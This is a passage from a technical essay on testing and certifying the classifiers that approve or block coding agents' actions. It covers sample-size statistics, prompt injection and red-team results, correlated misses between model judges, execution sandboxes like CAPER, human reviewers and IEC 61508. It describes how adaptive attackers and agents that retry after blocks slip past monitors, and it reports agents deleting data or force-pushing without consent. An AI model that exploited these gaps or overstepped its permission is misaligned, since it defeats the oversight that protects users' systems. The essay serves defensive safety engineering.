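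The comparison with SIL 1 only illustrates the scale of the numbers, because a busy coding agent does not count as low-demand operation and a miss rate alone is not enough to establish a SIL. None of the intervals accounts for the difference between the tested actions and those a particular team's agents would attempt, which could easily matter more than sample size.

A perfect score needs the most careful reading. In July 2026 none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against each of three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4 per cent. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and a model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. If the ten runs always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent trials, and the upper limit would be about 4 per cent. Between these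 extremes, the effective number of trials is roughly

720 / (1 + 9*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With *r* at 0.5, there would be about 131 effective trials and an upper limit of 2.3 per cent. The Claude results cannot show which value of *r* is right, because every run had the same outcome. The 42 successful attacks on OpenAI's Codex in the same evaluation could have come from as few as five scenarios.

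Even the 4 per cent limit applies to the whole product, not the classifier. The agents resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, so the safeguards had only about two left to stop. Stopping two out of two is consistent with a miss rate as high as 78 per cent.

Small trials of stop functions are also weak evidence of reliability. Siemens's humanoid robot came to a balanced stand in all twelve trials in which it lost communication, but that result rules out only failure rates above 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

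### Why testing alone cannot support the strictest claims

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone used a learned model as a safety function. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a typical aviation requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail about once in ten billion hours. Testing a single copy until it failed would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait for the first failure to about 114 years, but one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

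They also examined whether testers could save time by fixing each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 faults before it met the requirement. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but run quickly in tests. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same requirement needs about 16 days of testing. Permission classifiers come close to this exception because each decision is short and testers can run thousands in parallel, so 30,000 test decisions need not take long. But somebody also has to check whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes much longer than running the program.

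Genuine dangerous actions with reliable labels are the scarce resource in testing a classifier. The table shows how long the invented company's own agents would take to produce enough of these actions to test the limits set earlier for three levels of harm.

| Severity | Permitted miss probability | Dangerous actions needed, with no misses | Demands per day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.022 | 135 | 90 | 1.5 days |
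| Serious | 0.00022 | about 13,600 | 9 | 4 years |
| Grave | 0.00001 | about 300,000 | 1 | 820 years |

The company can check its limit for minor harms within a week, but it cannot check the limit for grave harms from its own experience. Four years is longer than any version of the classifier is likely to remain in use.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered an observer with no prior knowledge of a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can therefore give only even odds on another 1,000. Someone who wants even odds on a million hours without a failure, but can test for only 1,000, must be nearly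 convinced that the program is reliable enough before the test begins.

A developer's good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that a new product will meet its requirement. If the last *n* products all met their requirements, and the observer again starts from ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After eight successes, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that the next product misses its requirement, even assuming it resembles the old ones.

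The limit that this work places on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and on the evidence that people can practically collect. Other writers have cited it as a fixed limit, such as a PFD of 0.0001, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They added that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the main doubts then become whether the test equipment works and whether the method for judging answers is right. The second doubt is especially serious for a classifier that judges people's intentions.

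### Combining a test with earlier evidence

Bayesian inference lets an assessor count evidence from before the test. The assessor first states how probable each possible miss probability seems, then revises those beliefs using the test results. Few assessors can justify a complete set of such beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 75 per cent confident that the miss probability is at most 0.001", and uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with it.

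Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe the worst case for a test without failures. Let *θ* be the assessor's initial confidence that the miss probability is at most *e*, and let *b* be the higher limit that the test has to establish. In the worst case, the probability *θ* sits exactly at *e*, so the classifier is no better than the assessor claimed. The remaining probability sits just above *b*, where a bad classifier is hardest to expose. After *n* dangerous actions without a miss, the assessor's confidence that the miss probability is within *b* is at least

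*θ*(1 − *e*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

Suppose *θ* is 0.75, *e* is 0.001 and *b* is 0.01. After 204 dangerous actions without a miss, the first term is 0.75 × 0.815, or 0.612, and the second is 0.25 × 0.129, or 0.032. The confidence is 0.612 / 0.644, or 95 per cent. The zero-failure rule would have required 299 actions, so using the earlier evidence shortens the test by about a third.

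The saving depends heavily on the initial confidence. At 50 per cent, the assessor would need to test 326 actions, more than under the zero-failure rule. At 90 per cent, 83 would be enough, and at 95 per cent no test would be necessary. People therefore have an incentive to overstate their initial confidence. For current permission classifiers, 75 per cent confidence in a miss probability of 0.001 seems hard to justify, because published tests have found miss rates of several per cent or more.

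A single miss reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, however many successes follow. The assessor in this example never ruled out a perfect classifier, so the least favourable beliefs could place the whole 75 per cent at a miss probability of exactly zero, which one miss disproves. The assessor can avoid this by also stating a minimum miss probability, for instance that no learned classifier will miss fewer than one action in a million, which is easy to believe.

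Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how much testing such caution can require. Their assessor wants 99 per cent confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a standard prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, the software must handle 4,602 demands without failing, or 9,229 in total if it fails once. With only a partial statement of that prior, one of their examples requires 46,861 demands with no failures, 52,320 with one and 75,760 with two. The requirement with no failures is about ten times larger because the assessor does not assume details that they could not defend. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the partial statement strongly influences the result and that how best to derive one from varied evidence remains an open question.

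Long perfect records can even reduce confidence. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who suspects that successes may tend to follow one another for reasons other than reliability. At first each success raises the assessor's confidence, but after enough successes that confidence begins to fall. Test cases that were too easy, or a checker that failed to recognise failures, would also produce a very long run of successes. Confidence does not collapse this way for software simple enough that it might contain no faults, but nobody could plausibly say that of a learned classifier with known misses.

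### What has to be true for the count to mean anything

Daniels and Tudor object to the whole statistical approach because it treats each run of a program as having the same chance of success. One of their examples is a program that counts its runs and fails when the counter overflows, at run 65,536. After 65,535 successes, a tester would be highly confident in a program that was certain to fail on the next run. Another of their programs runs perfectly for four years and then fails on 29 February.

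In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies that these examples break the method's rules. A valid trial starts from a known state, and its outcome does not depend on earlier trials. He says engineers can meet these conditions for a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, because the system resets fully after each use and they understand its surroundings well. He argues that no statistical model justifies confidence about a kind of input that the test never included, such as the leap year.

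A permission classifier meets the first condition better than much ordinary software. A trial can consist of one session record and one proposed action, and if the model keeps nothing from one decision to the next, there is no hidden counter to overflow. The leap-year example is more troubling because users and agents keep producing new kinds of request and command, so a classifier regularly receives inputs unlike any in its test. Ladkin's reply defends the mathematics but does not cover those inputs.

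#### Representative demands

The tested actions have to occur in the same proportions as in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical. They describe software with a maintenance mode in which its normal function fails. If the command that switches this mode on never appeared in the operating history but occasionally appears in a new user's inputs, that user will have failures that the history doesn't show.

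#### Correct labels

Ladkin and Littlewood also require that every failure is detected and that none is falsely reported. If reviewers notice only a share *q* of the misses, a test without a recorded miss supports a limit of about 3 / (*nq*) instead of 3 / *n*. If they notice half, the test must be twice as large to support the same limit. This correction works only if the reviewers overlook misses at random. If they make the same mistake as the classifier, for example because both accept "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, no number of tests will reveal it.

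Labelling harmless actions as harmful can also distort the result. In a test of 30,000 actions, a labelling error rate of one in 1,000 could produce 30 apparent misses, whereas a classifier at the 0.0001 limit would be expected to make three real ones. The labels therefore have to be more reliable than the classifier.

#### Independent trials

According to Salako and Zhao, it is sensible to assume that demands are independent when they are rare and both the system and its surroundings reset between them. A coding agent that attempts six deletions in response to one vague request does not meet these conditions. It is safer to count the request as one trial and record a miss if any of the six deletions gets through. Likewise, confirming the limit of 0.0002 that Pai derived for an aircraft's sign detector would take about 15,000 separate signs. With twelve images of each sign, the 180,000 images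 would still count as only 15,000 trials.

#### An unchanged classifier

A test count applies to only one version of the classifier, including its prompt and rules. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after developers correct the cause of a miss, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the correction made no difference than to start again from zero. If a team restarted the count after every correction, it could keep making small changes and retesting until one version passed by luck.

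### Why developers build artificial tests, and what those leave out

Real dangerous actions are scarce. In March 2026, Anthropic had only 52 to test its classifier on, but it could generate 1,000 artificial data leaks. Artificial cases are also the only practical way to test for grave harms, since no company would wait for its agents to attempt them hundreds of thousands of times.

However large an artificial test is, it cannot measure what its designers left out. Suppose a share *s* of real demands belongs to kinds that the test omits, while the test represents the rest perfectly. If the classifier misses nothing in *n* tests, the highest miss rate consistent with the result is about

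*s* + (1 − *s*) × 3 / *n*,

because the classifier might miss every demand of the omitted kinds. With *s* at 2 per cent, 300 tests support a limit of about 3 per cent and 30,000 tests a limit of 2.01 per cent. Further testing would hardly help, so the team would do better to look for what it had omitted. Incident logs and audits of approved actions can reveal some of the missing kinds, but nobody can measure *s* exactly.

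The designers also choose how much of the test to devote to each kind of danger. If they know the miss rate for each kind and how often it occurs in real use, they can weight the miss rates by those frequencies to estimate the overall rate. They can then test rare, grave dangers heavily without distorting the estimate, though an error in the assumed frequencies will also affect it.

#### Attackers and agents that adapt

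Testing a classifier on a sample of attacks measures its average miss rate, but an attacker looks for the attacks it misses. Suppose a classifier misses one in 1,000 attacks drawn at random. An attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The attacker could then repeat whatever had worked, and the classifier might miss it nearly every time. The average of one in 1,000 would still be correct for attacks drawn at random, but it would no longer describe the attacks the classifier faced.

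An agent can have a similar effect without hostile intent, because what it tries next depends on what the classifier just blocked. A test that replays a fixed list of single commands doesn't capture these retries. Testers can include them by letting the agent continue after each block and counting the whole episode as a miss if any dangerous attempt gets through.

#### What red-teaming adds

Anthropic and Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week pilot of red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately search for a system's failures. They inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared its successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld. The new version caught about half of those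 the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Over the shared and withheld attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

The withheld attacks provide the most useful evidence because the developers could not have tuned the classifier to them. If it had originally missed 12 per cent of them, the reported changes would bring the rate to about 8 per cent. The reduction is good evidence that the changes helped against attacks of this kind. Anthropic warns against reading the 7 per cent as a miss rate for real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything it expects Claude to do unprompted. It also does not give the number of attacks, so outsiders cannot calculate a confidence interval.

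A red team can prove that a weakness exists, and it may find a whole category of danger that the ordinary tests omitted. If it finds nothing, that shows only that those particular people did not find a weakness with the effort they made. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing of software as, at best, a way to help find faults, not a measure of reliability.

Repeated rounds of finding and fixing faults bring smaller and smaller gains. In one command and control system, almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. The testers had found the most frequent faults first, and the remaining ones appeared too rarely to be found quickly. Red-teaming may uncover some rare faults sooner because it deliberately tries to trigger them, but for the same reason it cannot show how often they would occur naturally.

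### Can years of use replace a test?

Engineers call a component "proven in use" when they accept its operating history as evidence of reliability. This approach is attractive for classifiers that already make huge numbers of decisions. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has an annex on the statistics. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) calls the annex unhelpful as a guide. According to IEC (2026), the third edition revises the annex with new wording, explanations and examples.

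Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case in which a client wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million hours of operation without a relevant failure. The hours are more than enough for the formula, but the claim usually fails because the client cannot show that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones. There may also be conditions that nobody thought to record. In another case they cite, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a jammer.

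The same difficulty applies to permission classifiers, because their users do different kinds of work. Anthropic reports that Adobe uses auto mode to build and check pricing pages, while Nuro uses it for research agents that run overnight. A year without trouble at one company would be weak evidence that the classifier is reliable at the other. The default classifier's underlying model also changed between March and November 2026, so a year's records would combine results from at least two classifiers.

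Unnoticed misses are an even greater problem. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's table, showing that a function meets the SIL 1 limit on the hourly scale takes 300,000 hours without a failure. One agent would need 34 years to reach that total, but the invented company's 5,000 agents, running day and night, would reach it in 60 hours. In that time they would attempt about 250 dangerous actions, and a classifier that missed 17 per cent would let through about 42. If nobody noticed those misses, the company would record 300,000 hours without a failure.

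A miss is a dangerous action that the classifier approved, so the company would have to look for misses among the approved actions, not the blocked ones. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses one in 10,000 of those, which is the company's limit, a miss would occur once in 100 million actions. An auditor who checked approvals at random would need to examine about 300 million of them without finding a miss to confirm, at 95 per cent confidence, that the classifier meets the limit.

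Auditors can reduce the work by checking deletions, uploads and changes to live systems more often than routine commands, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They could also collect dangerous actions from backups, complaints and other sources that do not depend on the classifier's decisions. If one version of the classifier had blocked all 299 dangerous actions found this way in a fair sample of one company's work, the company could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate was below 1 per cent. A 1 per cent miss rate would be far better than any published for auto mode, but still 100 times the company's limit.

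## Combining the classifier with fixed rules, other checks and people

The invented company cannot show by testing that a classifier meets its limit for grave harms, one miss in 100,000 dangerous actions, but it can arrange its systems so that a classifier that misses more often is good enough. The permitted miss probability is *H* / (*D* × *c*), where *H* is the tolerable harm rate, *D* is the number of dangerous actions that reach the classifier, and *c* is the chance that a miss does lasting harm. If the company cuts either *D* or *c* to a tenth, the permitted miss probability rises tenfold.

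### Taking work away from the classifier

Sandboxes and fixed rules reduce *D*. Suppose the company's agents attempt one grave action a day, and a fixed rule stops 99 per cent of them. The classifier then receives one every 100 days, and its permitted miss probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001. A test of about 3,000 dangerous actions, instead of 300,000, could confirm that the classifier meets that limit. The test actions would have to resemble those the rule lets through, which may be harder to recognise than the ones it stops.

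The most dependable rules restrict what the agent can access, whatever commands it writes. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete records, the database rejects every deletion the agent attempts. Engineers can confirm this by reading the account's permissions, without running thousands of trials.

Making actions reversible reduces *c*. The company could hold deleted files for 30 days before erasing them, or keep backups that the agent's login cannot access. Neither measure helps if a password or customer list leaks, because nobody can recall data once it has left the company.

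The classifier should handle only actions that are right in some circumstances and wrong in others. No coding agent needs to erase the company's backups, so a rule can forbid that outright. But agents need to delete branches, and whether a deletion is acceptable depends on what the user asked for.

### A rule in the software and a rule in the prompt

Claude Code's settings offer two ways to prohibit an action absolutely. The first is a deny rule, a pattern that ordinary software compares with each action before the classifier runs. According to Anthropic, if an organisation puts the rule in its centrally managed settings, a match blocks the action and nothing later can overrule it. The second is an entry in "hard_deny", the list of unconditional blocking rules described earlier. The classifier reads these plain English entries with the rest of its instructions, so they stop an action only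 if the classifier recognises that one applies.

A deny rule fails when the same action appears in a form that the rule's author did not foresee. Anthropic warns about this for rules that match the beginning of a command, and recommends a small program that inspects the full text when a firmer check is needed. An English instruction such as "never send customer records outside the company" covers forms that nobody listed. For a serious danger, it makes sense to use both a deny rule and an English instruction.

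Rules that allow actions need the same care. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, but narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests, still let matching commands skip the classifier, and those commands can include destructive options. A stricter setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which delays each one.

Fixed rules work best on the dangers their developers had in mind. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested 174 text patterns on three collections of agent actions. The patterns missed about 6 per cent of the dangerous actions in each of the two collections that developers had used to tune or extend the patterns. They missed 52.9 per cent in the third, which covered cloud services and other areas outside the rules' main target.

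### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers have a way to use a component that they cannot verify. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system as long as a much simpler one could still bring it to safety. A monitor checks this continuously and switches control to the simple controller before it is too late. Once engineers have verified the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, the complex controller can fail in any way without endangering the system. The ASTM International standard F3269 applies the same idea to aircraft under the name runtime assurance.

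For a coding agent, the simple controller is usually trivial to build because it only has to refuse the action, but the monitor is hard. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, explain that rule-based monitors work well when instruments can measure the system's state and experts can write down what makes that state hazardous. In computer vision, there is often no straightforward alternative to a neural network, so the monitor has no independent way to check what an image shows.

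In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) used a verified rule to check a neural network that detects pedestrians for a simulated car. They wrote a formal requirement that, while a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the network must detect them with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames, and software generated a monitor from it. In 100 difficult scenarios, with fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In one failure it caught, the network lost a pedestrian in the glare of a low sun, and the monitor raised an alarm because someone it had been tracking had vanished without leaving the area.

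In the other two failures, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose adding a rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. But a monitor in a moving car could enforce that rule only by first establishing that the object was a pedestrian, which is what the network was meant to do. The high catch rate is also partly due to the design of the test, which counted a failure when the network broke the same requirement that the monitor was built to check.

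Combining different kinds of monitors can reduce undetected errors, but the monitors also reject correct results. Dario and colleagues studied a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made an error in 20.2 per cent of images. One monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted range, another checked for images with unusual brightness, colour saturation or similar properties, and a third checked for unusual activity inside the network. Together they reduced undetected errors to 10.5 per cent of images, but they also rejected correct results in 31.1 per cent of images. The researchers consider the resulting availability too low for a safety-critical system.

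A simple program cannot determine whether an action is dangerous when the danger depends on consent. For example, it can establish that a command deletes a branch, but not whether the instruction "clean up old branches" authorised the deletion. A permission gate therefore relies on a learned classifier for this decision, in a role that the Simplex architecture reserves for a verified component.

### The arithmetic of two checks

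If no single check is good enough, a team can add a second and run an action only if both approve. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions would together miss 1 per cent if their errors were independent. Engineers allow for common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once, with a number called the beta factor. If *p* is the miss probability of each check and *β* is the share of its misses that come from a shared cause, the probability that both miss is about

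*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]².

With *p* at 0.1 and *β* at 0.3, the shared cause contributes 0.03 and independent coincidences contribute 0.07², or 0.0049. The total is about 3.5 per cent.

| Share of misses with a common cause (*β*) | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

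The common cause matters more as the checks improve. Before the invented company set separate limits for each level of harm, its limit was one miss in 10,000 dangerous actions. Two checks that each missed 1 per cent of dangerous actions would just meet that limit if they were independent, but with *β* at 0.3 they would miss about 30 times as many as it allows. However good the second check is, it can reduce misses by a factor of at most 1 / *β*, or about 3.3 in this case.

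Two checks can fail together even without a shared defect, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose each check catches all of the easiest 80 per cent of dangerous actions but only half of the hardest 20 per cent. Each then misses 10 per cent overall. If their errors on the hard cases are independent, both miss the same action in a quarter of those cases. Together they therefore miss 5 per cent of all dangerous actions, rather than the 1 per cent given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

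### How far the errors of models coincide

Yang measured this for checks on agents' actions, using the 174 patterns and several language models as judges. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, two Claude models missed 10.5 per cent each. Both missed the same 5.2 per cent, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.46. The patterns alone missed 13.4 per cent, but the patterns and one of these judges both missed only 1.3 per cent, almost exactly the figure expected under independence.

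Using judges from different companies brought no clear improvement. When three judges were already in use, a fourth caught between 0 and 13 of the actions they had let through, depending on which judge was added last, while the patterns caught between 17 and 28. These counts treat a request for human review as a miss. Extra patterns for cloud services lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent but caught nothing that the judges had let through, so a check's score when used alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to the other checks.

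The near-independence of rules and judges is promising, but it rests on only seven joint misses, and Yang states that the data do not establish independence. On another research team's collection, where every check missed most of the dangerous actions, the rule-and-judge pairs were about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Neither test included an attacker who adapted to the checks. Yang also could not determine how much of the judges' overlap came from hard cases, because estimates ranged from 32 to 62 per cent depending on the method.

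Studies of other tasks also find that models' errors coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. The 60 per cent figure is not a *β*, because it does not measure how often both models are wrong. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies, so better judges may not be more independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent voters.

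Different people also make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs that different developers had written from one specification often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this partly to developers reading ambiguous passages in the same way. Two judges could make this kind of mistake by both reading "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push.

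A second model still brings some benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining different models to write programs improved reliability, but by less than half of what would be expected if the models failed independently. A team therefore has to measure the miss rate of the combination, because multiplying the separate rates gives too low a figure. Each added check also brings more false alarms, as with the driverless train's three modules.

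### Running the command before approving it

A check that has different information may help more than another model that reads the same transcript. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studied models that approve payments and recommends counting the independent sources behind an approval instead of the votes.

One new source of information is what a command does. A coding agent might run "make clean", which carries out whatever steps a project file lists under "clean". In one project this removes temporary files, and in another it could delete the source code. A classifier that reads only the command cannot tell which will happen.

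*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presented a system called CAPER that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, here, no network access. CAPER saves a copy of the container, runs the command and records which files it changes, which passwords or keys it reads and which connections it attempts. It condenses this record into a report, typically under one kilobyte, and a language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the command's output. Otherwise, CAPER restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

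The researchers tested CAPER on two sets of tasks. SABER contains 682 ordinary-looking requests that can lead to harm such as deleted data or a leaked password. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, contains 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for secretly damages a file. Each task is paired with a harmless version that has the same request and command, and blocking the harmless version is always a false alarm.

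| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The observed effects account for most of the gain on the second set, because they allowed the approving model to stop the dangerous commands without also stopping most of the safe ones. Without the report, the same model let 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects from the code instead of observing them, harm fell to 3.9 per cent, but the approver still blocked the same share of the twins.

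The overhead is small. Copying, tracing and restoring add about half a second to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approving model takes about three seconds with or without the report. The whole system costs $0.019 per SABER task, compared with $0.017 for the same approving model without the report.

The comparison with auto mode is fair to the two methods, but it does not measure Anthropic's product as supplied, because the researchers used a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. Every task in the second set also involves the danger that CAPER was built to detect. The SABER result is more informative about ordinary use. On SABER, CAPER cut harm by about two-thirds compared with no approval, but the share of tasks completed safely fell from 57.4 to 48.6 per cent. Each system attempted each task only once, and no attacker tried to deceive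 CAPER.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPER cannot undo effects outside the container, which excludes some of the hardest cases for a permission gate. Cancelling a colleague's job on a shared cluster or force-pushing to a shared server changes another machine, so a trial run with no network would show only that the command tried to connect. Even a complete report of the command's effects would not show whether the user had consented.

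Deciding before the changes take effect is also safer than relying on the agent to reverse them. The researchers tested an alternative, YoloFS, that showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and let it undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Of the 36 tasks in which it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm.

### Classifiers that may decline to decide

A classifier that has to answer "allow" or "block" must guess when it is unsure. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, examine classifiers that can abstain. Abstaining divides a classifier's original errors into two parts:

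original error rate = errors it withholds + errors that remain.

Abstaining also withholds some correct answers. In a test on detecting network attacks, abstaining on 24.45 per cent of cases reduced one classifier's errors from 12.33 to 2.25 per cent of all cases, but about 59 per cent of the withheld answers would have been correct. On data about faults in a control system, abstaining reduced another classifier's errors from 12.57 to 0.13 per cent, and nearly all the withheld answers would have been wrong. The benefit therefore depends on how closely a classifier's uncertainty matches its errors, and a classifier will not abstain when it is wrong with high confidence.

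Something else must then handle the undecided cases. Zoppi and colleagues note that a car might brake and a railway system might treat the lack of an answer as a reason to stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply shut down. For a coding agent, the software could withhold the action, as auto mode does when its classifier gives no verdict, or send it to a slower check or a person.

An abstention counts as a catch only if someone then stops the action. One judge in Yang's study abstained on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions and referred them for human review. If a reviewer stopped all 47, the judge's miss rate would be 1.4 per cent. If they all went ahead, it would be 9.8 per cent. A supplier that reports only the lower figure is assuming that reviewers, whom the customer has to provide, will stop every action referred to them.

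Even a classifier that rarely abstains can require many reviewers. If the invented company's classifier abstained on 1 per cent of a million daily actions, it would send reviewers 10,000 cases a day, but they can handle only 100. Either the classifier must abstain on no more than one action in 10,000, or an automatic check such as a trial run must resolve nearly all the cases before they reach reviewers.

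### When a person adds an independent check

A person can catch a classifier's misses only by looking at actions that it approved or has not yet judged. In many designs, people review only blocked actions. They can correct false alarms, but if they mistakenly approve a dangerous action, they turn a successful block into a miss. Auto mode puts the user in this position when it calls them in after three blocks in a row.

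Claude Code's "ask" rules request a person's approval for chosen actions, such as uploading code, before the classifier runs. The reviewer therefore has no classifier decision to rely on, and the classifier cannot permit the action on its own. Like deny rules, ask rules match patterns in the command, so they have the same gaps.

If people do see the verdict, they may simply accept it. Let *m* be the classifier's miss rate, *a* the share of its wrong approvals that the reviewer accepts without checking, and *h* the reviewer's own miss rate on the rest. The combined miss rate is

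*m* × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*].

If *m* and *h* are both 10 per cent, a reviewer who checks everything reduces the combined rate to 1 per cent. A reviewer who accepts 80 per cent of the approvals unchecked reduces it only to 8.2 per cent, even though both arrangements formally include human oversight.

Hiding the classifier's verdict from human reviewers does not guarantee that their errors will be independent of its errors. The paid testers in the August experiment never saw the classifier's decisions, yet they stopped about 15 per cent of the dangerous commands it caught and only 5 per cent of those it missed. Some dangerous commands were probably harder for both the testers and the classifier to recognise.

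A reviewer helps most by checking information the classifier did not have. If an agent asks to cancel a job, for example, the reviewer could look up the job's owner in the cluster's records. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary, or the classifier's explanation of why the action is safe, is likely to repeat any mistake in it. Checking properly takes time, so a company should reserve it for the few actions that could cause serious harm.

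The company can measure what its reviewers contribute by occasionally showing them a simulated dangerous action marked as approved by the classifier. If it showed them 29 such actions and they stopped every one, it could be 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than one in ten actions of that kind. The simulated actions would have to arrive unannounced and at the ordinary working pace, because people pay closer attention when they know they are being tested.

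## How safety standards classify learned software, and where they fail

Fixed rules, backups and human checks can lower the reliability that a permission gate needs, but a company that wants an accepted assessment still has to find a standard the gate can meet. No published safety standard fully covers how to assess a language model that decides whether an agent's actions go ahead. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, is the closest match for what the gate does.

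### What IEC 61508 requires of software

Under IEC 61508, a safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole safety function, while software has a separate grade for systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. A SIL 2 function normally needs software of at least SC 2. For software to qualify for a grade, developers specify everything it must do for safety, divide the design into modules, test each module and then the assembled program, and trace every requirement to a test. The standard's tables list techniques for each step and recommend more of them at higher grades.

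This grade also takes the place of a measured failure rate. In the 2025 draft of the third edition, IEC accepts that nobody can generally quantify the probability of systematic failures. It still lets developers claim that a function meets its target failure figure once they have met all the requirements. Engineers calculate the hardware's share of the figure and infer from the rigorous development that software errors are rare enough. IEC bases its requirements on judgement and industrial experience, mostly with hand-written programs. A permission gate has measured miss rates but no development process that assessors have learned to trust.

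Many gates would fall outside the scope of the IEC standard because it excludes a system that can make the risk tolerable on its own and needs less than SIL 1 to do so. The invented company's fleet-wide limits, converted to hourly rates, illustrate this.

| Severity | Permitted misses per day | Permitted misses per hour | SIL for frequent demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 | 0.08 | Less than SIL 1 |
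| Serious | 0.002 | 0.00008 | Less than SIL 1 |
| Grave | 0.00001 | 0.0000004 | SIL 2 |

Only the limit for grave harms is strict enough to need a safety integrity level (SIL), and the company cannot confirm by testing that this limit is met. The IEC standard mainly covers injury and environmental damage, but companies may also use it to protect equipment or products, which would include protecting a customer database.

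### Trying the standard's routes on a permission gate

The 2010 edition gives three routes for using existing software in a safety function. The first is for software whose developers followed the standard, the second is for software with a good enough operating history, and the third has an assessor examine evidence about software developed in some other way. Each route also requires a safety manual that describes the software precisely enough for an assessor to judge a function that depends on it.

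#### Development to the standard

This route starts with a complete specification, which a learned model lacks. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a learned component's training data act as its specification. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete.

Auto mode has an advantage over most learned models because its prompt contains written rules. But the model may not meet the requirements in those rules, as auto mode's misreadings of users' consent showed. The rules also use terms such as "authorised", whose meaning depends on what each user intended.

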